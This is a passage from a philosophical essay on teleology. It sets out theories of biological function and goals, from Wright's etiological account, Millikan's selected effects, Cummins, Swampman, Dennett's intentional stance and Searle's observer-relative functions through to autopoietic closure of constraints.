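- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z results from X's being there.

If X is the heart and Z is pumping blood, the second condition holds. The first also holds, since an embryo has a heart because its ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped them survive and pass on the genes from which hearts develop. This does not require backward causation, even though the embryo's heart has to form before it can pump, because the pumping that explains it happened in earlier generations. Thumping also results from the heart's being there, but it did not help those ancestors breed, so hearts are not there because they thump.

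Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with decisively changing the direction of the debate. But Wright did not accept that "because it does Z" meant "because things like it did Z in the past". Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objects that Wright never explains how a heart's pumping now could cause it to be there now. She is right that the solution works only if the explanation appeals to earlier hearts.

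### The leaking hose

Christopher Boorse objected in 1976 that Wright's definition counts too many things as functions. Suppose a laboratory hose springs a leak and gives off a noxious chemical, which knocks out every scientist who comes to mend it. The leak persists because it knocks scientists out, and their collapse results from the leak, but knocking them out is not the leak's function. Boorse also pointed out that obesity can help sustain itself by keeping a person sedentary, though nobody thinks that this is its function.

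The selected-effects account excludes these cases by requiring a particular kind of history. Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection selected it. Millikan, who coined the term "proper function", uses it more broadly. Roughly, she requires an item to be a copy of earlier items that performed the function, and to exist because they performed it. The leak persisted, but it was not a copy of earlier leaks and did not displace others that were worse at knocking out scientists.

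Copying and competition usually occur together, but *Etiological Theories of Function* (Buller 1998) separates a strong version of the theory from a weak one. The strong version requires that selection favoured a trait over alternatives, while the weak version requires only that the trait's effect helped ancestors to reproduce. Garson illustrates the difference with a gene variant that spreads by luck until every member of a small population has it. The environment then changes so that nobody could survive without it. The variant now persists partly because it keeps its bearers alive, but selection never favoured it over a rival, since none remained, so only the weak version gives it a function. The weak version also excludes Boorse's hose, because leaks do not reproduce, so his example supports requiring inheritance better than it supports requiring competition.

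Defenders of the account also have to say how far back to count selection. The cave fish *Phreatichthys andruzzii* has the remnant of an eye. Selection once favoured the eye for sight, but biologists regard the remnant as an organ without a function, not as a malfunctioning eye. Most defenders therefore count only recent selection. Paul Griffiths proposes a period long enough that, given the mutation rate and population size, a useless trait would have begun to shrink.

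### Cummins and the diseased heart

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argues that functions in science do not explain why a part is there at all. Suppose that a block of stone fell from an ancient ruin onto a mosaic, and that the local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. Its function is to cast that shadow, but it is there because a building collapsed. Cummins thinks that scientists refer to functions to explain how a larger system manages to do something, much as one might explain an assembly line's output by describing the task at each station. The definition runs as follows:

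A part of a system has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis of how the system can do G, if the part can do F and the analysis correctly explains the system's ability to do G partly by citing the part's ability to do F.

The heart thus has the function of pumping relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen. Its ancestry is irrelevant, so a heart that came into existence this morning could have the same function. This fits much of physiology. William Harvey knew nothing of natural selection when he announced in 1628 that the heart's function is to circulate the blood. Neander replies that she is analysing what modern biologists mean by "function". Millikan says that she is identifying what functions are, not what anyone means by the word, just as chemists identified what water is when they discovered that it is H₂O. On her view, Harvey could recognise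 the heart's function without knowing what made it one, as people recognised water before they knew any chemistry.

Cummins's definition has difficulty accounting for malfunction. It requires that a thing be able to perform its function, so a diseased heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping. Cummins allows people to say that a device has a function it cannot perform when they have its designer's intentions in mind, but he considers this use of the word irrelevant to science. Yet physicians speak this way about organs, which nobody designed. Cummins's definition also gives clouds the function of making rain, relative to an analysis of the water cycle, whereas Millikan insists that clouds are not for anything.

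On the selected-effects account, a heart's function depends on its ancestry, so a heart can have a function that its present condition prevents it from performing. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling, which also depends on history. Illness does not change the fact that a woman is her brother's sister or that her heart is descended from hearts that pumped.

Millikan gives two reasons to doubt that failure can be defined without history, by comparing a diseased heart with what hearts normally do. First, typical members of a category may fail at their function, as when most of an animal's mating displays attract no mate. Second, what a thing normally does depends on which conditions count as normal. Millikan imagines every mouse except one, called Amos, being sent into outer space. The average conditions for a mouse would then be those of outer space, where Amos would be disposed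 chiefly to explode. To get the right answer, "normal conditions" has to mean something like the conditions in which earlier mice survived by running from cats. Anyone who defines goals by what a system tends to do must also explain which conditions count.

On the selected-effects account, the history of selection thus provides a standard of success without a designer, but it leaves open whether failing to meet that standard is bad for anyone. A honeybee's barbed sting lodges in the skin of a large animal, and the bee dies when it tears itself away. If selection favoured barbs because they lodge, a sting that slips out has malfunctioned, even though the bee is better off.

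### Swampman

If purposes depend on history, an object without the right history has no purposes, whatever it can do. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined such an object in 1987, in a passage that Millikan quotes in *On Swampkinds*. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. The replica walks to Davidson's house, appears to greet his friends, and seems to write philosophical articles. Davidson held that it could not recognise the friends, because it had never met them, and that it meant nothing by its words.

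Millikan accepts a similar result for functions. If a molecule-for-molecule double of a person came together by accident, its apparent heart would not be for circulating blood, its scratching would not be for relieving an itch, and none of its parts could malfunction. She compares the double to fool's gold, which looks enough like gold to mislead people who know what "gold" means. She argues that nothing as intricate as a human body actually exists without a history of selection, so intricate, useful parts are a reliable sign of purpose. But purpose itself consists in the history. She compares this to litmus paper, which turns red in acid, although acidity does not consist in turning paper red.

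Many philosophers find this incredible. Richmond, in *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, presents their case by describing a Swampman who weighs the pros and cons of a career and gives thoughtful answers to questions about it. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls such critics "Swampman intuitionists". Defenders of the historical view reply that a scientific definition need not respect intuitions about imaginary cases. They also appeal to other intuitions, as when the American philosopher Fred Dretske imagined a whirlwind that assembles an exact copy of his Toyota. The needle on the copy's fuel gauge moves as the tank empties, but Dretske expected people to agree that showing how much fuel is left is not the gauge's function.

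The comparison with fool's gold is weaker than Millikan suggests. A chemist can tell fool's gold from gold by its composition, but no examination of Swampman's body would distinguish him from Davidson, and a cardiologist could use everything she knew about hearts to keep his beating. Millikan can reply that the cardiologist would be relying on luck, because only a coincidence made Swampman resemble human beings. Coincidence does explain his origin, but once he exists, ordinary causes keep his heart going, and his lack of a past does not affect any prediction about what he will do next.

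Swampman has functions by Cummins's definition and goals by the feedback theorists' tests, and neither account appeals to anything supernatural. Nor does Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard's alternative, which bases functions on how a system maintains itself now. Naturalism by itself therefore does not require a history of selection. The case does not refute the selected-effects account, though, since its defenders can accept an odd conclusion about something that will never occur.

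### From the function of a part to the goal of an organism

A creature with ordinary ancestors may have many functional parts and still have no goal. Okasha points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are not an activity. The functions of an animal's parts do not give the animal a goal either. For example, the pattern on a moth's wings may have the function of hiding it from birds without the moth trying to hide.

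Function and goal are closer in the case of behaviour. Saying that the function of a bird's dance is to attract mates is almost the same as saying that this is the dance's goal, and if a swallow's migration has the goal of reaching a warmer place, so does the swallow. But a behaviour's function and goal can still differ. Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light indicate that they are keeping the light around them constant, which Wright called their goal. He took the function of the movement to be keeping their oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators, but accepts the distinction. The movement is directed at a level of light, but selection favoured it for something that usually accompanies that level.

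Selection may also explain less about an individual than it seems to. On the leading theory, zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Garson doubts that this explains why a particular zebra, Amadi, has stripes. On his view, selection explains why stripes are common, but Amadi has them because of the genes he inherited and the way he developed. If that is right, natural selection explains why so many swallows fly south, but not why this swallow does so today. Explaining this swallow's own goals would then require looking at its own history.

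### Learning within a lifetime

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that learning can give an individual animal reasons for what it does, but that natural selection does not. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a tone is sounding. Some state of the rat's brain already registers the tone, but at first this state has no connection with pressing. The rat presses the lever by accident during a tone, and food arrives. After this happens several times, the rewards have connected the brain state to the movement, so the tone now makes the rat press. Dretske called the tone a triggering cause, because it sets off the movement. The structuring cause is whatever connected the brain state to the movement, which here includes the fact that earlier presses brought food.

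The rat's pressing fits Wright's definition because it occurs on account of its effects. Those effects happened to the same rat, so learning comes closer than natural selection to explaining a goal of the whole animal. But it does not show that the rat is pursuing food now. After long training, one rat may keep pressing out of habit even when the food has come to make it ill, while another with the same history of rewards stops at once. Okasha notes that animal behaviour researchers often reserve "goal-directed" for behaviour that comes from an animal's representation of the goal, which a history of reward does not guarantee.

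Learning also tests the requirement that functions depend on copying. Millikan has denied that all proper functions come from genetic selection. She gives some items derived functions, so a learned habit can inherit its purpose from the mechanism that produced it. Garson prefers to count learning itself as a form of selection. An infant finds that a piercing cry brings its father faster than a soft one, so it keeps the piercing cry. Similarly, one group of neurons may outlast another because of what it does. Neurons leave no offspring, but Garson thinks such differences in survival are enough to create functions. Machine training raises the same issue, since training keeps some internal settings and changes others because of their results.

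This rule may cover too much. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but a rock's hardness is not for resisting the waves. Garson at first excluded the rocks by requiring that the competing items affect one another's chances of lasting. Critics replied that rocks in a tumbler meet this requirement because they grind one another down, and Garson accepts that the requirement needs more work. But going back to requiring that the items be copied would not solve the problem. Bedau argued that clay crystals can, under certain conditions, reproduce and undergo natural selection, yet a crystal that fails to split has not malfunctioned. The rocks are therefore not a special reason to reject functions acquired through learning.

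If learning can create functions, these may conflict with inherited ones. The brain's reward system evolved to direct animals towards things such as food and sex, but in an addict, learning may have shaped it to direct the person towards cocaine instead. The philosopher Harriet Fagerberg treats such conflicts as an objection to Garson's theory, while Garson thinks they are a real feature of organisms. People do have conflicting aims, so a theory of goals should allow for conflict. But Garson's theory leaves open which of the two, if either, is the person's goal.

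### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps at small dark things that move across its view. In a pond these are usually flies or other insects, but in a laboratory the frog will also snap at pellets and swallow them. Frogs snap because snapping fed their ancestors. It is equally true that those ancestors survived by snapping at flies and that they survived by snapping at small dark moving things, since in their ponds the two were mostly the same. A frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake if the function of snapping is to catch flies, but has succeeded if the function is to catch small dark moving things. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this example to argue that natural selection cannot determine which description of the function is correct.

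Selection can distinguish between some effects that always occur together. Every heartbeat pumps blood and makes a sound, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive. The frog is a harder case because both descriptions of its prey are relevant. The prey's size, darkness and movement explain why the frog's ancestors snapped at it, and its food value explains why snapping benefited them.

Millikan determines what the frog's visual signal represents by looking at how the frog uses it. The signal guides the tongue, which supplies the stomach, and these could perform their functions only when the object was food. The signal therefore represents food, and it is false when a pellet triggers it. Neander looks instead at what natural selection equipped the frog's visual system to detect, which is something small, dark and moving. On her view, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has represented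 it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. A frog would misrepresent large, still leaves if brain damage made it snap at them.

Both answers rest on facts about the frog's history, and neither philosopher shows that the history alone favours one of them. Okasha makes a related point. Snapping leads to catching an insect, which leads to a meal, then to survival and offspring. Selection favoured snapping because of the whole chain, so choosing one link as "the" function is partly a matter of convention. History rules out many purposes, such as making a splash, but it leaves several possible standards of success, just as the feedback loop left open whether the thermostat was regulating the room or its own metal strip.

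Learning can narrow the range further. A toad that has been stung by a bee may refuse bees afterwards, though they are still small, dark and moving. Its snapping now depends on what its prey did to it, so a description based only on size, colour and movement no longer fits. But if the toad learns from taste, its history fits both "prey that nourishes" and "prey that tastes right", and an experimenter could separate the two with flavoured pellets.

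## 1971 to the 1990s: real goals or an observer's description

Neither the frog's history nor the thermostat's feedback loop determines a single goal, and there may be nothing further to discover in such cases. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has whatever goals best predict its behaviour, and that two different sets of goals may predict it equally well. John Searle, another American philosopher, argued that people assign all functions, even the heart's, but that conscious minds have purposes that don't depend on who describes them.

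### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways for a chess player to predict a computer's next move. From the physical stance, she traces the currents through its circuits using the laws of physics. From the design stance, she assumes the computer will work as its designers planned, and follows its program line by line. In 1971, the best chess computers were already too complex for either method to be practical. The player therefore assumes that the computer has information about the board and is aiming for checkmate, works out the most reasonable move, and expects the computer to make it. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Philosophers call a state intentional if it is about something or directed at something, as beliefs and desires are.

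At first, Dennett left aside whether the computer really had beliefs and desires, and said only that treating it as if it did gave good predictions. In *True Believers* (1981), he argued that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that its desires are equally genuine. The software agent would qualify. Someone who knows nothing about its code can predict that it will try another airline by assuming that it wants a seat on a Friday flight and has registered that one airline rejected the card.

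Dennett's account sets none of the strong requirements. Its only test is prediction, which a system can pass whatever its material, mechanism or past. The risk is that everything passes. Dennett considers a lectern that could be said to believe it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move. He excludes the lectern because everyone already knew it would stay put, so attributing the desire adds no predictive power. The marble in its bowl fails for the same reason.

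Dennett counts the thermostat as having a goal, but only as a minimal case. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its internal states have little to do with heat in particular. If engineers add a camera that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, the device suits far fewer other jobs, so its goal is more definite. On this view, real goals do not begin at any particular point in the series from thermostat to human being.

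An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning goals, and a being with enough knowledge of physics could do the same for people. Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. If goals exist only for observers who need them, the stockbroker would have none from the Martians' point of view. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss the fact that the broker could have placed the order with countless other movements and had the same effect on the market. In his view, people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

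### Patterns and compression

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explains what makes such a pattern real. A pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found it. His main example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, one yes-or-no answer per dot. If the dots form evenly spaced bars with a few exceptions, stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. If the dots are random, no description is shorter than the list.

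The same test can apply to a goal. Suppose that a rat runs through a forked maze 200 times, and that before each run an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to put food on the left or the right. A colleague knows where the food was each time and wants to know which way the rat turned. The experimenter could send the answer in two ways:

- **A complete list:** 200 turns at 1 bit each, which makes 200 bits.
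- **A goal with exceptions:** say 20 bits to state that the rat turns towards the food and how many exceptions there are, plus 8 bits to identify each exception. If the rat went the wrong way 4 times, this makes 20 + (4 × 8) = 52 bits.

If the rat had ignored the food, it would have gone the wrong way about 100 times, and the second message would have been about 820 bits long. So the claim that the rat pursues food can be false, and its truth does not depend on anyone noticing the pattern. Researchers have since developed mathematical versions of the intentional stance.

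But compression is not enough to identify a goal. "They stopped at the bottom" is a short description of where 200 marbles came to rest, although the marbles had no goal of getting there. "The rat turns towards the smell of food" is about as short as "the rat turns towards food" and fits the same runs, so compression can't show whether the rat's goal is the food or its smell. Dennett's test establishes that a regularity exists, but something else has to make the regularity a goal.

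He also argues that talk of goals would remain useful even if the physics were completely known. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly three "on" neighbours is on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. In principle, an arrangement of about ten trillion cells could work as a computer and play chess. An observer could use the rule to predict every cell perfectly, but only after an immense calculation. An observer who knows which groups of cells stand for which moves can skip that calculation and make a good guess at the next move by looking for a strong one.

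Dennett accepts that two patterns may be equally real. Suppose Brown and Jones attribute different sets of beliefs and desires to Ella. Both predict her behaviour well over the years but fail on different occasions. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. Even if she does, Dennett says, Jones may treat this as one of the errors he expected from his simpler scheme, and there need be no deeper fact about which scheme described her real beliefs.

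This is hard to accept. Dennett concedes that events in Ella's last moments would favour Brown, and that someone who had examined her in enough physical detail might have predicted them earlier. He sets this evidence aside because collecting it means leaving the intentional stance. That is reasonable for someone who wants quick predictions, but someone explaining what goals are has no reason to ignore the inside of the system, where the two torpedoes in the empty sea differed.

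### Searle's argument that people assign all functions

Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, asks how money and governments can exist in a world of physical particles. There would be snow near the summit of Everest even if nobody had ever existed, but a piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people treat it as one. It is still an objective fact that the paper is a five-dollar bill, and someone who denies it is simply wrong. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy*, sets out how Searle extends this contrast to functions, which Searle says "are never intrinsic but are always observer relative". The argument can be put in five steps:

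1. Some features of a thing, such as its mass, exist regardless of observers. Others, such as being a screwdriver, exist only relative to people who make, use or regard the thing in a certain way.
2. Saying that a thing has a function means more than saying what it causes. It places the thing in a system defined partly by values or purposes, and implies that the thing is supposed to have a certain effect.
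3. Apart from conscious minds, nature contains causes but no values or purposes.
4. The values and purposes behind every function therefore come from conscious observers.
5. All functions, including the heart's function of pumping blood, are therefore observer-relative.

The first step makes a real distinction but groups makers, users and onlookers together. Kroes points out that people can turn a screw with a coin, whose shape suits it to the job, but a coin is not a screwdriver. Use and a suitable shape are not enough to make something a screwdriver, so Searle needs a way to separate an object's proper function from an accidental one. The designer's intention is the natural candidate, though Kroes asks why it should count for more than the user's. Miller, in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, notes that designers do intend a tool's shape and effects, but considers Searle's further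 claim that being a screwdriver is observer-relative "either false or trivial". Later observers cannot change what a designer intended, because that is a fact about the past.

The second step fits how people talk about malfunction, since a diseased heart is still supposed to pump. Cummins would reject it, because he defines functions by what parts contribute to a system's abilities and leaves out what they are supposed to do.

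The argument depends mostly on its third step. Searle holds that a biologist who says what the heart is for assumes that survival is valuable. But a doctor can explain what each part of a malaria parasite is for while hoping to kill the parasite. Searle could answer that the doctor adopts the parasite's survival as a standard for the sake of the description. Millikan and Neander would say that the doctor need not adopt one, because the history of selection already sets the standard. The third step is true only if they are wrong, so Searle needs a separate argument that history supplies only causes, not standards.

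Even if every purpose comes from a conscious mind, that mind need not belong to a human observer. Searle later wrote that other species also impose functions on objects, citing beaver dams and birds' nests. In that case, a dam's function depends on the beaver and not on the biologist watching it.

The conclusion also concerns functions, not goals. Searle thinks that certain nervous systems produce conscious minds, and that these minds are directed at things in their own right. On this view, the traveller's wish to fly on Friday is intrinsic, and the argument gives no reason to doubt that. It does count against the bacterium having goals, since Searle holds that every unconscious mental state could in principle become conscious. His position comes close to a strong composition requirement, but one that requires a nervous system rather than just living matter.

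### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett and Searle agree that a machine's purposes depend on people, but they disagree about whether human purposes are any different. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), Dennett uses the example of a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state he calls Q, and the machine releases a drink. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it into Q, but this counts as an error.

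Panama's quarter-balboa has a different design from the American quarter, but for some years American mints struck it from the same metal stock, so vending machines cannot distinguish the two coins. If someone moves a machine to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, those become the correct coins and American quarters become slugs, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett says that even the first quarter-balboa accepted counts as a success if the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose the machine to accept them. If the machine arrived by accident, its first response means nothing, and it acquires the new purpose only when somebody sees that the machine is useful there.

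Most philosophers accept that there may be no fact about whether a vending machine has made a mistake, but Dennett's opponents insist that people are different. Suppose a man called Jones travels, without knowing it, to a planet where animals that look just like horses belong to another species. When he sees one, Dennett's opponents say, there is a fact about whether he mistakenly believes it is a horse or correctly believes it is one of the local animals. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact about Jones either.

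A new owner can give the machine a new goal without changing its mechanism, but a man like Jones does not acquire a new goal just because someone else has found a use for him. A soldier whose commander uses him as a decoy still wants to live. Dennett can explain much of this as a difference of degree, since a person can detect and respond to changes in circumstances in many more ways than a vending machine can.

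Dennett therefore imagines a much more capable artefact: a robot built by a man who wants to see the twenty-fifth century, to protect him while he hibernates inside it until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots. It forms plans of its own, some of which may last a century, and another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission. Dennett argues that if the robot's goals are merely derived because of its origin, so are human goals, since natural selection built human bodies as what Richard Dawkins called survival machines for genes, much as the man built the robot to preserve himself.

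The natural reply is that selection has no purpose to pass on, and Dennett himself stresses that it has neither foresight nor purpose. But if a derived goal is one that a maker or user gave to a thing, the maker or user must have had a purpose in giving it. Human goals are not derived in this sense, because selection had no purpose, unlike the sleeper, who wanted to survive. Dennett answers that a chain of derived purposes has to begin somewhere, and can begin with a process that never represents its purposes. He is right that a naturalist must trace purposes back to something that had none. But that means selection produced purposes without passing any on, so human or animal goals could be the first in the chain.

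Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, uses "derived" more loosely, to mean that something outside the system at least partly explains its directedness. Selection then doesn't need a plan, but Dennett's argument works only if selection can explain why people have the minds they have. The philosopher Elliott Sober doubts that it can, for much the same reason that Garson gives about the zebra's stripes. Sober holds that mutation and inheritance explain an animal's traits, and that selection only removes the alternatives. Neander disagrees, so even with the looser meaning, Dennett's argument depends on a disputed claim.

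These replies don't show that an artefact can have only derived goals. If purposes can arise from a process that has none, the fact that someone made the robot doesn't by itself show that it has no purposes of its own. Dretske suggested to Dennett that a robot could acquire such purposes by learning, though it could not have them when it was first built. Dennett objected, following Fodor, that nothing marks the end of the learning period, after which a state's meaning is fixed and errors become possible. But a gradual boundary can still be real, as the one between childhood and adulthood is. Dennett's stronger objection is that if trial and error can give a state its meaning during one animal's life, selection should be able to do the same over many generations.

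### Three ways to depend on an observer

Dennett describes the meaning of human mental states as "just as derived, and hence just as subject to indeterminacy of interpretation" as the vending machine's. He thus infers indeterminacy from derivation, though the two are separate claims. Searle likewise moves from the claim that people assign functions to the claim that functions are observer-relative. At least three claims need separating: that someone assigned the goal, that the correctness of attributing it depends on the describer's interests, and that several attributions fit the facts equally well. For each claim, one case in which it is true and the other two are false is enough to prove that it entails neither of them.

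| Case | Someone assigned the goal | Attribution depends on the describer's interests | Several attributions fit equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat whose manual states that it regulates the air in the room | Yes | No | No |
| Lightning that "wants" the best path to the ground | No | Yes | No |
| A frog that snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually flies | No | No | Yes |

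The manual establishes that the thermostat's derived goal concerns the temperature of the air rather than that of the metal strip. Even a neighbour who doesn't care about the temperature would be wrong to say that the maker had assigned a different goal. The lightning example comes from an electrician explaining to Dennett how to protect a water pump. Nobody gave lightning a goal, and although no rival goal fits its path as well, the description is acceptable only as shorthand for someone with the electrician's practical concerns. Nobody assigned the frog a goal either, and both descriptions of its prey fit its history regardless of what anyone wants to know about frogs.

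If two descriptions fit the frog equally well, a biologist's interests decide which one the biologist uses, but not whether it fits. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this understates the conflict, because Brown and Jones make different predictions about Ella. Even so, how often each of them is right does not depend on anyone's interests.

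A part can also have a function that nobody assigned, even if its maker assigned it a different one. Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, imagines Alice, a biologist who builds living cells from non-living molecules. After a blow to the head, she confuses the part that processes energy with the part that stores information, but she still assembles the cell correctly. She intends the first part to store information, yet it keeps the cell alive by processing energy. Nguyen concludes that processing energy is its biological function, although nobody assigned it and the cell has no history of natural selection. A defender of the selected-effects account would deny that the part has any biological function yet, but because of the cell's history rather than Alice's opinion.

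### Goals and temperature

If a goal consists in physical or historical facts, it need not depend on an observer any more than temperature does, a comparison Kertész (2023) makes in *On the Status of Teleological Discourse*. The temperature of a gas depends on the average energy of its molecules' motion. People choose the scale and pay attention to temperature because it matters to them, but the gas would be just as hot if nobody measured it. Explaining temperature in terms of molecules did not make it a fiction. Kertész thinks that goals likewise belong to certain complex systems, and that people evolved to detect such systems. People sometimes see purposes where there are none, because a false alarm usually does little harm.

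The reply works for any account that defines goals by facts about the system, such as a feedback loop's reference value or what selection favoured, but it does not show which account is correct. Scientists kept the concept of temperature because it supports precise predictions about how heat flows and gases expand, and a definition of goals would also have to prove useful. The comparison is weakest on normativity, since no temperature counts as success or failure for a gas. Someone who identifies goals with physical facts must therefore explain how those facts set a standard of success. Kertész looks for the answer in how organisms maintain themselves, because it is bad for an organism when a part it needs to survive stops working.

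## 1970s to 2025: goals as the self-maintenance of living systems

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described in chemical terms how an organism's parts produce and preserve one another, which Kant had been unable to explain. They called this autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a bounded network of processes that makes the components those processes depend on. Their minimal example was a single cell. Its membrane keeps the reactions together, the reactions renew the membrane, and the cell keeps its organisation while its molecules are replaced.

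Maturana and Varela did not think that this gave a cell any goals. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, quotes their description of living systems as "purposeless" machines. They held that purposes belong to people's talk about their own actions, much as Searle later held that observers assign all functions. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, attribute this view to their opposition to contemporaries who credited the genetic programme alone with an organism's self-production, or who explained purposes by evolution, which is too slow to account for what one organism does. Neither objection shows that an individual organism has no goals, and Varela eventually changed his mind. In a 2002 article with Andreas Weber, published after Varela's death, he argued under Jonas's influence that life has "intrinsic teleology".

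The definition of autopoiesis did not explain why producing itself would give a system goals. García-Valdecasas compares a cell with a set of molecules in which A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. This set also produces itself and lacks only a boundary, but he sees no goal in it. In a theory called the organisational account, Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio, Leonardo Bich, Maël Montévil and others try to specify which kind of circular causation gives a system a goal.

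### Constraints and closure

A constraint is a structure that channels a process while staying unchanged on the timescale of that process. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, gives the examples of a pipe, which directs water, and an enzyme, which enables a chemical reaction and is still there afterwards. The definition specifies a timescale because few structures last forever. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, a study of Kant's influence on the organisational account, uses the example of human skin, which limits the loss of heat and water from hour to hour, though new material replaces the old over about a month.

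Constraints also allow energy to do useful work, as the American biologist Stuart Kauffman argued. Exploding gunpowder spreads in all directions unless it is confined by the walls of a cannon, which direct the blast so that it throws a ball. But making the walls takes work too. Nahas and Sachs, in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, add that a car engine harnesses petrol in the same way, and that people build and repair the engine. A living thing uses some of the energy it harnesses to renew its own constraints.

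A system has closure of constraints when each of its constraints depends on another for its production or upkeep, and that other constraint depends, directly or through others, on the first. A simple example is an imaginary cell, much simpler than any real one, with three constraints that all wear out. Its membrane stops molecules from drifting away. An enzyme turns food into new membrane molecules. An assembler joins small molecules into new enzymes. If the assembler breaks up, its pieces fit themselves together again as long as they stay close to one another.

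| Constraint | Process it channels | What renews it |
|---|---|---|
| Cell membrane | The drift of molecules | The enzyme, which makes membrane molecules |
| Enzyme | The conversion of food into membrane molecules | The assembler, which makes enzymes |
| Assembler | The joining of small molecules into enzymes | The membrane, which keeps the assembler's pieces together |
| Engine cylinder | The expansion of burning petrol | A mechanic |
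| Crankshaft | The conversion of the pistons' push into rotation | A mechanic |
| Oil pump | The flow of oil over moving parts | A mechanic |

Suppose someone destroys every enzyme in the cell. The assembler makes more, and the cell recovers if this happens before the membrane gives way. But if a poison blocks each new enzyme, the membrane loses molecules that nothing replaces. The assembler's pieces then drift apart, and nothing can make enzymes even if the poison disappears.

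The engine also has a loop, because the crankshaft drives the oil pump and the oil slows the wear on the crankshaft. But the pump needs the crankshaft to run, not to exist. An engine can sit in a dry garage for decades and keep all its parts, whereas the imaginary cell would soon have no parts left if it stopped.

Some natural cycles also fall short of closure. In the water cycle, seas give rise to clouds, clouds to rain, rain to rivers, and rivers to seas. The philosopher Georg Toepfer counts this cycle as teleological, but Mossio and Bich reply that the slope of the land directs the river, and the cycle does not produce the land. A river does cut its own bed, but the water would circulate even if it did not. In a cell, by contrast, the constraints are part of the circle of causes.

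### Existence as a goal

Mossio and Bich argue from closure to goals roughly as follows:

1. The activity of a system with closure maintains the constraints that make this activity possible.
2. The system therefore exists partly because of the effects of what it does.
3. An explanation of why something exists that cites its effects is teleological.
4. The effect that explains this system's existence is the upkeep of its own conditions of existence.
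5. This upkeep is therefore the system's goal.

As with Kant's tree, no effect comes before its cause, because the enzyme that the assembler makes tonight is not the one that maintained the membrane this morning. The goal is also intrinsic, since no maker or user supplies it. A knife is for cutting, which does nothing to keep the knife in existence, whereas Mossio and Bich hold that an organism's goal is its own existence. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* adds that conditions such as prey and shelter are not part of the goal, because the animal's own organisation does not produce them.

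The claim that citing effects makes an explanation teleological resembles Wright's definition of function, so Boorse's leaking hose is an obvious test for it. Closure excludes the leak because a crack in a hose needs no upkeep and the leak does not rebuild the hose.

Mossio and Bich think closure also gives rise to norms. A system with closure has to behave in certain ways or it ceases to exist, so they take its conditions of existence to be the norms of its activity. A part has a function if it is one of the constraints that closure maintains. The heart, for example, has the function of pumping because circulation keeps the body, including the heart, alive.

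The enzyme has to work if the cell is to last, but it also has to stop if the cell is to die, and the laws of chemistry favour neither outcome. Mossio and Bich can reply that the cell's survival until now helps to explain why the enzyme is there, while its future death does not. This difference singles out survival without relying on anyone's preferences. It is less clear that it makes survival a standard, but defenders of the selected-effects account also move from what an effect explains to what a part is supposed to do.

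### Present organisation against past selection

On the organisational account, Swampman would have functions and goals from his first minute, because his heart, lungs and blood would keep one another going. Christensen and Bickhard defend this kind of view in *Function as Design versus Function as Usefulness* by attacking Millikan's. They argue that if she is right that an accidental double has no functions, having a function makes no difference to what a thing does. Her defenders can accept this, as Garson's comparison with being a sibling suggests, but then such functions cannot explain how an organism works now.

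Christensen and Bickhard also accuse the selected-effects account of circularity. They argue that selection favours a mutation only if it is already useful, and that "useful" is itself a normative word. This objection is less convincing, because a mutation spreads if its bearers leave more offspring, and a biologist can count offspring without judging anything to be good.

Their best argument concerns degrees of failure. Heart failure kills a monkey unless somebody intervenes, but mild shortsightedness may do it little harm if it relies more on its hearing and its group to notice predators. On the selected-effects account, both are simply failures to do what selection favoured. A theorist could add how strongly selection favoured each trait, but that would show how much the trait mattered to the monkey's ancestors, not how much its failure matters to this monkey. The honeybee's fatal sting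 is a similar case. A theory based on how an organism keeps itself alive is better suited to explaining what is bad for it.

### Flames and hurricanes

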